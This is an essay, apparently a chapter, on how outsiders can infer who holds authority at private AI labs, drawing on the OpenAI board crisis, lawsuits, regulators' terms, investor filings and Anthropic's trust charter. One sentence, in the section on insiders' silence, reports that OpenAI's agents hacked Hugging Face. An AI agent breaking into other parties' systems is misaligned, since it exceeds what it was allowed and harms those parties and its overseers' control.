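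However, witnesses often have motives of their own. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a court declaration and accused him of lying to employees. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor. That is a good reason to look for corroboration, but not to ignore him, because people who distrust a chief executive tend to leave, and competitors are the most likely to hire them.

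Even an honest witness sees only part of what happened. Toner could describe what the board heard about ChatGPT, but she had no first-hand knowledge of why management had kept quiet. When reporters withhold a source's name, readers can't judge the source's motives or tell whether one article's "person familiar with the matter" is the same person as another's "source with direct knowledge".

### OpenAI in November 2023

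On November 17, 2023, OpenAI had six directors. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article, list them as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The last four dismissed Altman as chief executive. Formally, nobody could overrule them. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had no stockholders who could replace its directors, and Microsoft had no vote on the board despite having invested about $13 billion. Yet Altman was back within five days, and three of the four had lost their seats.

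On legal advice, the board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", so outsiders had to guess what he had done. Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI, asked around about embezzlement and sexual harassment and found nothing. Some people thought a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Altman's advisers were talking to the press, and one of them, Chris Lehane, blamed a coup by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that worries about AI. Early coverage therefore relied heavily on Altman's side. In December, Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*), but she didn't give her full account until the following May.

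In an interview summarized by Gizmodo, Toner said two executives came to the board in October 2023, told it they couldn't trust Altman and showed screenshots as evidence. She also said Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her removed, after she co-wrote a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she rejected the theory about a technical breakthrough.

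OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about the breakthrough two months earlier. A committee of its new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In its summary, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and said it was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and the committee wanted to keep him, so their agreement on this point makes it fairly reliable.

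OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review leaves out the possibility that the board lost trust in Altman partly because of what he told it about safety. Sutskever had sent the other directors memos, based on about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, that accused Altman of deceiving them about safety procedures, among other things. Outsiders can't check the summary against a fuller report. People involved in the review told Farrow and Marantz that WilmerHale never wrote one and briefed the committee orally. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said a written report wasn't needed.

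The summary is more useful on the board's formal authority. It says that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The company was defending its chief executive, so it had no reason to concede that the board was entitled to dismiss him unless that was true.

Insiders have added most to what outsiders know about the reversal. Within hours of the dismissal, the venture firm Thrive Capital paused an investment that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let many employees sell stock worth millions of dollars, and suggested that the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who left with him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Most had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, and they could work at Microsoft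 if he did not return.

The directors also lost the support of their own allies. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that the board felt unable to disclose that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had supplied some of its most detailed evidence (quoted in Manton, 2025). The directors had made her interim chief executive and counted on her to calm the staff, but she led the revolt against them. She later told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared with the board was accurate, and she has described the crisis under oath in Musk's lawsuit (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition reveals new details about Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI*). Sutskever also changed sides, because he feared that OpenAI would not survive without Altman.

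Altman has said that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought back. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that Farrow and Marantz's account differs. They report that Altman flew home the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", with lawyers working next to his bedroom. He also texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a board of Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. Those three became the board, so Altman had helped to choose the people who would investigate him.

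The old directors still had to agree to this, and they made an outside investigation a condition of leaving. Their legal rights gave them bargaining power even after they had lost the staff's support.

At the time, Lawfare concluded that meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" was a "chimera". The later evidence supports the narrower conclusion that employees and investors could reverse the board's decision within a week when a large payout was at stake, another company was offering jobs and the directors would not explain themselves. If the board had told staff that their chief technology officer had provided much of the evidence, fewer of them might have signed, though nobody can know. The outcome depended at least partly on how the directors used their power, and not only on how much they had.

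### Rival accounts of a dismissal at Thinking Machines Lab

Years of reporting have settled many of the facts about OpenAI, but the departures from Thinking Machines Lab are harder to explain. On January 14, 2026, Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, fellow co-founder Luke Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz.

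The Information noted straight away that the two companies gave different accounts. Woo and Palazzolo's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* relied on one person familiar with the matter for what Murati had said. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* drew on a source with direct knowledge. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation that included a statement from Zoph.

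| Whose version | Explanation | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Murati, speaking to staff | Poor performance and talking to competitors | One unnamed person, in Woo and Palazzolo |
| Murati, speaking to staff | "Unethical conduct" | One unnamed person, in The Information |
| Source with direct knowledge | Misconduct in 2025 broke Murati's trust, and she dismissed Zoph over later problems before she knew he was going to OpenAI | *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* |
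| Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications | Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and she dismissed him on Wednesday; OpenAI had been planning the hire for weeks | A public post and a staff memo |
| The Journal's sources | Zoph and two others asked for him to have more decision-making power; Murati asked why he hadn't been doing his job and dismissed him two days later | The Independent |
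| Zoph | The company dismissed him only after learning that he would leave, and never gave him performance or conduct as the reason | On the record, in The Independent |

Several of these could be true together. According to Simo, Zoph told Murati on the Monday that he might leave. If the argument over decision-making took place two days before the dismissal, it happened that same day. Murati could have known that he might leave without knowing where he would go. She could also have had complaints about his conduct for months and acted on them only when he was about to leave anyway.

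Accounts conflict over Murati's reason for dismissing Zoph. He called any suggestion that the company had cited his performance or conduct when it dismissed him "false and defamatory". His denial covers the reasons the company gave him, which may differ from Murati's own. She has said publicly only that the company "parted ways" with him.

In every account, including OpenAI's, Murati made the decision to dismiss Zoph, and he could not stop her even though he was a co-founder with a senior title, at least two allies and another job waiting. In the Journal's account, he also asked Murati for more power, which suggests that she could grant it. This is good evidence that she had practical authority over the lab's senior staff in January 2026. But it doesn't confirm her reported voting rights, because a chief executive can often dismiss an officer without a board vote, and none of these accounts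 describes what the board did.

She had the power to dismiss Zoph but not to make Metz and Schoenholz stay. Unlike OpenAI's directors, she kept her position, probably because far fewer people were ready to leave with Zoph. He left OpenAI in June, as Field reported in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (2026). Now that he works for neither company, he may be freer to give a fuller account, unless his exit terms prevent it.

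### Why insiders keep quiet

Exit agreements commonly include a confidentiality clause, which forbids former employees to reveal what they learned at work, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticize the company, even using only public information. Companies usually offer extra pay in return. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was instead making departing employees sign in order to keep stock they had already earned.

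In a passage quoted by Willison, Piper wrote that the agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. Altman apologized the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

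Former OpenAI employees then gave Vox the documents. Two of the termination agreements had to be signed within seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person didn't sign, OpenAI warned that people who refused would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional company-run sales that are often the only way to sell stock in a private lab. On April 10, 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity, which let OpenAI cancel that equity in several circumstances.

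Altman's signature shows that, as chief executive, he approved a document containing the power to take back equity. It doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, but it makes his ignorance of them hard to believe or, if genuine, worrying in itself. His claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat of losing it could still silence people.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that the company was releasing most former employees from these terms and would not cancel vested equity. OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. According to Quartz, it made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Those agreements most likely involved senior people who had negotiated their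 exits and had probably seen the most.

Confidentiality clauses remained, and they cover the kind of detail that would show who approved what. The following month, current and former employees publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* examined why their charges were so thin. The clauses may be part of the reason. One of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million.

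When insiders stay silent, people tend to read meaning into departures. Fortune (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July, a few weeks before the company confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The dates alone don't show whether he had objected to anything or whether anyone overruled him.

### Whistleblower protection in 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing some employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting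 channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A finance manager who heard that the chief executive had overruled the safety team would not qualify. Covered employees are protected only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act on the report.

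SB 53 might still bring out evidence about who decides on releases. If a lab went ahead with a release without an approval that its SB 53 framework required, a safety researcher who saw this could report a violation. This would be harder at xAI, whose framework doesn't name an approver.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under that rule.

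These American protections mostly cover reports to officials or managers, so they don't help someone who wants to tell a journalist how a lab makes decisions. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, and it covers contractors and former employees.

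### Testing an insider's account

The first thing to find out about a story is how many sources it has. WIRED's first report on Zoph, *Two Thinking Machines Lab Cofounders Are Leaving to Rejoin OpenAI*, attributed to one source the allegation that he had shared confidential information with competitors, and said WIRED had been unable to verify it with him. eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* stated the allegation as fact, attributed it to plural "sources", and omitted the caveat, with no sign of new reporting.

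Suppose a source is four times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. A reader who starts at even odds should be 80% confident after hearing from one source, and 94% confident after hearing from a second, independent one. Ten articles based on the first source should leave the reader at 80%. According to Nolan (2025), two nonprofit watchdogs assembled "The OpenAI Files" from legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. The compilation is a convenient guide to the allegations, but, like the ten articles, it doesn't add an independent source for the stories it repeats.

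It also matters whether the reporter saw a document or only heard about it. Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's memos, so there is little doubt about what he alleged. The messages he attached are better evidence of whether he was right than his commentary is. In one exchange, Murati asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, about Altman's apparent claim that Kwon had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need safety approval. Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI's representative called the matter "not a big deal" and didn't dispute the message in the published reply.

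A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Kokotajlo expected to give up a great deal for the freedom to criticize OpenAI, so he probably did not invent his concerns, though he could still have been mistaken. Few witnesses speak against their own interest on every point, so it helps to assess their claims separately. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* does this with Toner's claims, which lets a reader accept her account of what the board knew and reserve judgment on Altman's motives.

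Readers can also compare a company's response with the exact claim. Vox asked OpenAI whether and how the equity clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem, but he didn't say that Altman had been unaware of the clauses.

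## What courts, regulators and listed investors bring into the open

Compelled disclosure is information that a company or its staff hand over because the law requires it. A witness under oath has less room to avoid a question than a company's lawyer speaking to a reporter, because the other side's lawyer can repeat the question and a judge can order an answer.

Only some outsiders can demand information about a lab's internal governance, chiefly government agencies, the lab's stockholders and people suing it. Everyone else sees what a court or agency later publishes, which is usually a small part of what the lab handed over. Officials may therefore know who approved a model's release when journalists and researchers do not.

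### How a lawsuit brings documents out

During discovery, the stage of an American civil case before trial, each side can make the other produce relevant documents. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath outside the courtroom, in depositions, and subpoena people and companies that aren't part of the case. A protective order usually bars the parties from sharing confidential material.

The public may get to see a company's document when a lawyer files it with the court. The company can ask the judge to seal it, which keeps all or part of it out of the public file. In California's federal courts, a company generally needs compelling reasons to seal evidence attached to a motion that could decide the case, but only good cause if the motion concerns a side issue. Exhibits shown to a jury are the hardest to keep secret, because lawyers question witnesses about them in open court.

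Which documents become public therefore depends on what lawyers think will help them win. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support his claims. Emails that favored OpenAI on the same points could have stayed private unless OpenAI's own lawyers chose to use them.

Even a party to a case can't see everything. Musk's companies also sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging a conspiracy to monopolize the market for AI chatbots, and Apple settled in September 2026. The judge refused OpenAI's request to see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). The claims against OpenAI go to a jury in March 2027, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported, so more of OpenAI's internal documents may soon become public,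 though the case concerns competition, not who runs the company.

### Inside OpenAI, from Musk's exhibits

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its first years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for betraying the nonprofit's mission.

The exhibits are most informative about Microsoft's authority over OpenAI. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, and it had no board seat either. But an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had put in most of the money. Microsoft had put in 85% of it, so it could block any of these decisions alone, and the other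 partners could not block one it supported.

Wetter also testified that these rights covered OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A financing round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing that change by the end of 2025, so withholding consent would have been very costly for OpenAI. The 12% investor in the hypothetical lab Birch had the same kind of contractual veto. The memo became public more than six years after its date, and only because a former co-founder sued.

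The text messages are better evidence of practical authority, but it is easy to read too much into them. In January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella replied that sooner was best, and OpenAI launched the subscription on February 1. Altman was evidently consulting OpenAI's largest investor about a product launch, but he had proposed roughly that date himself, so the exchange doesn't show that Microsoft chose it.

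Another thread dates from the last days of the November 2023 crisis, when Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. In the version filed in January 2026, the rejected candidates' names were blacked out. An unredacted copy, introduced during Nadella's testimony in May, showed that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had given a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged objecting to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither was on the board that followed. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later.

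The thread shows that Microsoft could influence the names Altman put forward, but it is weaker evidence of whether Microsoft could have stopped the board from choosing someone else. GeekWire's first article called this influence "something closer to a shadow veto", which is somewhat too strong. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Lawrence Summers was "too risky", yet Summers became a director. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Altman was not a director at the time and still had to reach agreement with those who were.

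Testimony in the case also supported some of what insiders had already told the press. In depositions, Helen Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that they had received no notice of ChatGPT's launch, as Toner had said publicly. Altman replied that the product was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. The two sides therefore largely agree on what the board was told but disagree about whether it mattered.

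Mira Murati's recorded testimony helps explain why she supplied complaints about Altman and then supported his return. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Ilya Sutskever testified that he had not sent his memo to Altman, then a fellow director, because he expected Altman to make the board's discussions disappear.

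Some testimony concerned plans for control that never took effect. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's account that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and for his control to pass to his children after his death. Musk told the court that he was defending the original safety mission. Altman had an obvious interest in his account of Musk's plans, and a failed plan doesn't show who held power afterward.

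Expert evidence needs more care because readers can easily mistake it for a finding of fact. Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards, testified that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several key areas. But Piedmont Exedra reported that he was answering questions in which Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume certain facts. One assumption was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer could say how a board should respond to such conduct, but he did not know whether it had happened.

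The court never settled that question. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the allegations, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge said the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its finding, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that an appeal would be difficult. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December.

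The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI was well governed, and Musk's allegations are not established just because the exhibits are authentic. The trial did not change the documents' value as evidence. Websites such as Internal Tech Emails reproduce some of them, so readers can check a quoted line against the surrounding messages.

### The stockholder's right to inspect

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing by directors, can demand to inspect the company's books and records and go to court if the company refuses. Employees who own stock have this right unless they have validly waived it by contract, but journalists and customers do not.

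This right once covered quite informal records. When the data company Palantir was still private, its investor KT4 Partners tried to find out why it had changed an investors' agreement in a way that weakened KT4's rights. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let KT4 have relevant emails, because Palantir had conducted much of its business by email and its formal board papers would not have shown why it made the change.

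Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The amended law defines books and records by a list that includes the charter and bylaws, board minutes, materials given to the board for its decisions, recent annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Emails and text messages aren't on it. If the company has no minutes, a court can still order it to produce a substitute. For anything else outside the list, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential.

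The list does include stockholder agreements under section 122(18). A stockholder in Birch with a proper purpose could probably obtain the agreement that protects its chief executive, even though it isn't on file with the state. The right is therefore still valuable for obtaining evidence of formal authority.

Stockholder inspection is now less useful for finding out who holds authority in practice. A stockholder investigating a disagreement like the one over Holden Karnofsky's vote at OpenAI would normally get the minutes and might never learn that conflicting notes existed. The company can also make confidentiality a condition of inspection, so a stockholder who finds something may not be free to publish it.

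### What two attorneys general made OpenAI promise

A charity has no owners to hold its directors to account, so state attorneys general do. OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has power over the nonprofit, under a state law that covers out-of-state charities with assets or operations in California. Neither attorney general had comparable power over xAI or Thinking Machines Lab, which had no charity as a parent.

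In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. OpenAI revised the plan under pressure from both, and in October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. Jennings published her conditions in a press release, and Bonta published his in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

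| Subject | Published term | What the public doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | Only the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them | The board's reasons for its choices |
| Safety and security | On these issues the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | How directors classify a disputed issue |
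| Stopping a release | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds | The 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers, and the contract that gives it an "effective approval right" |
| The committee's chair | Not a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and see its board's papers | The papers |
| Changes to control | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or to weaken its right to appoint directors | The notices |
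| Continuing oversight | Senior executives are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter | What they discuss |

The nonprofit must also approve in advance a sale of the company or a change to its mission. It must approve most new stock that would carry a vote on directors, which stops the company from diluting the nonprofit's control by issuing shares to investors.

These terms show that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the *Preparedness Framework* might suggest. In the framework, the committee reviews decisions and asks for reports, but under the memorandum it can also stop a release by itself. The committee already had this power before the restructuring, and had it when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee used it then. The memorandum is also harder to change than the framework, because it ends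 only if both sides agree in writing and California can go to court to enforce it.

The published terms don't fully explain who can remove directors. Both documents give the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but don't use that word for the power to remove them. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, explains that this is because the company's charter also lets two-thirds of the stockholder vote remove directors, although other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

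How much this weakens the nonprofit depends on who holds the shares. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* put the nonprofit's stake at about 26%, and Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) put Microsoft's at 27%. If votes on removal are proportional to those stakes, the other shareholders have 74% of the votes, and about nine-tenths of those would have to support a removal the nonprofit opposed. Without Microsoft, they would have only 47%, which isn't enough. Even if investors succeeded, the nonprofit would appoint the replacement.

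A more serious weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. At the time of the restructuring, only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the terms required just one more such director within a year. If the company's directors neglected the mission, most of the people responsible for removing them would be those same directors.

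Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did try to use its authority by dismissing Altman in 2023, but had to take him back within days. The nonprofit's formal authority is well documented, but Weissman's doubt about its practical authority is reasonable.

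California's memorandum is also not an audit, because Bonta's office relied on information from OpenAI and stated only that it knew of no facts to the contrary. The office still saw far more than it published. In a May 2025 letter defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) referred to matters it had "discussed in detail with your office", and most of those discussions remain private.

### What competition authorities found

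Competition authorities want to know whether an investor has gained influence over a rival or a customer, so they ask about votes, board seats and vetoes. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It used its power to study industries, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

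The FTC's staff report, published in January 2025, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It found that the investors had received significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights, along with certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, to varying degrees. These partnerships were therefore more than ordinary supplier contracts. But "to varying degrees" could mean anything from a promise to call an investor before a decision to the veto in OpenAI's 2019 memo.

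Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to reach more definite conclusions, because it can review a partnership as a merger only if the investor has gained some level of control. The lowest level in British law is "material influence" over a company's policy, followed by de facto control, in which the investor effectively decides the policy, and then a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

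| Partnership | Date of decision | What the CMA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence; Microsoft's €15 million would convert into less than 1% of Mistral |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No need to decide about influence, since the deal fell below the British size thresholds |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
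| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control |

The decision on OpenAI is the most informative of the four, because an authority with access to confidential evidence concluded that Microsoft, an investor without a vote, had influenced OpenAI's policy since 2019. That date also fits the memo that later emerged in Musk's case. Microsoft also held a non-voting observer's seat on the board, but only from the end of 2023 until July 2024, so the seat can't explain the earlier influence.

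The Amazon decision cleared the deal because Anthropic's business in Britain was too small to qualify for merger review, so it does not show that Amazon lacked influence.

The New York Times reported in March 2025, from court filings it had obtained, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. An outsider who knew only that Google had invested billions of dollars could not have known that it had no say in choosing directors.

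### Private labs in their investors' accounts

A listed company has to report on its large investments, so outsiders can learn a little about a private lab from the accounts of its listed backers. Microsoft disclosed in its report for July to September 2025 that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. It used the equity method, under which an investor records its share of another company's profits or losses. Companies use this method when they have significant influence over a business but don't control it, so Microsoft's use of it is a small piece of evidence that it has influence over OpenAI but not control.

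Journalists quickly used Microsoft's $3.1 billion share of OpenAI's losses to estimate that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in three months. They assumed a 27% share, but that was Microsoft's stake after the restructuring closed in late October. GeekWire reported that the stake was 32.5% before dilution from SoftBank's round, which would imply a loss of about $9.5 billion. Neither estimate is exact, because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure and Microsoft's accounting share of the losses may differ from its ownership share.

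In the next quarter, the same investment added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income because the restructuring produced an accounting gain. Someone who applied the earlier method would have concluded that OpenAI had become highly profitable.

Amazon's filings have been more useful on voting. They described its investment in Anthropic as convertible notes, some of which had become nonvoting preferred stock, so a reader could tell that this stock gave Amazon no ordinary vote for directors. Alphabet's report for early 2025 recorded an unrealized gain of $8 billion on its stake in "a private company". Reporters identified the company as Anthropic, but the entry doesn't show what rights came with the stake.

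Investors only have to report what matters to their own stockholders. Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to put up to $2 billion more into OpenAI, and the public didn't find out until January 2023. The sum was large for OpenAI but small for Microsoft, which was earning about $60 billion a year. Microsoft's accounts also didn't reveal its target return. Planning documents from early 2023 that came out in court showed a target of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

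### What officials know and don't publish

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

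The answers could settle questions that charters and safety frameworks leave open, such as who knew about a failed test and who allowed the work to continue, but the public may never see those answers. Federal law bars the FTC from publishing companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it exempts documents that companies supply under a subpoena from freedom of information requests. If the FTC sues, it will probably quote a few of the documents in its complaint. If it closes the investigation, it may publish no more than a short letter, which would not be a finding that the labs' procedures worked.

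State regulators are gathering similar files. California already receives confidential risk summaries under SB 53, and New York will collect ownership statements under the RAISE Act.

Federal officials may now share in decisions about releasing models, and secrecy about their role also makes those decisions harder for outsiders to understand. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare noted that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

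In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the officials who test a model only advise the lab or can in practice delay the launch. Even a complete set of OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal documents might not show this, if officials ask for a delay by phone and the chief executive agrees.

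## How outsiders' inferences compared with later prospectuses

Outsiders seldom find out whether they understood a private lab correctly, because the documents they could check against stay private. Anthropic is an exception. People outside the company had been analyzing its Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023, some with access to the charter, and in October 2026 the company had to publish a prospectus that also described the trust.

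### What Anthropic and its lawyers described in 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust as an "independent body of five financially disinterested members". The members, who would own no shares, would choose and remove a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic's lawyers explained how the trust works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees hold Class T common stock, a special class of shares that first let them elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The charter also entitled them to advance notice of certain important board actions. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, which contained the trust's internal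 rules.

Both accounts mentioned a "failsafe", under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers added that the company, and stockholders who had held a big enough stake for long enough, could "enforce" the trust. Neither account gave the size of the supermajority or the stake. A reader in 2023 knew that the trust would come to elect most of the board, but could not tell whether it could safely use that power against investors' wishes.

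### What Stein-Perlman found in the charter

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who later ordered Anthropic's charters from Delaware, addressed this gap in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The failsafe could matter even if nobody used it, because trustees who knew that a modest majority could abolish the trust would have good reason to avoid provoking one.

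The missing numbers were in the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the part about the trust required approval from both the stockholders and the board. Stockholders could approve a change in either of two ways, neither of which counted the trust's own stock or non-voting preferred shares.

| Approval | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders, group by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
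| Or stockholders, all votes together | 75% | 85% |
| And the board | 75% of directors | 75% of directors |

The higher thresholds took effect a year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which Stein-Perlman dated to November 2024.

Suppose seven founders held equal amounts of voting common stock. Before November 2025, four of them could carry the founders' part of the group-by-group vote. After that, six were needed, because five would hold only 71% of the stock, which was too little. Any two founders could therefore block this route.

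The other route required 85% of the votes, so it needed support from the founders only if they held more than 15%. If they held 10%, for example, the other stockholders could reach 85% alone, provided nearly all of them agreed. Without a list of owners, Stein-Perlman could state the rule exactly but couldn't tell who had enough votes to use it.

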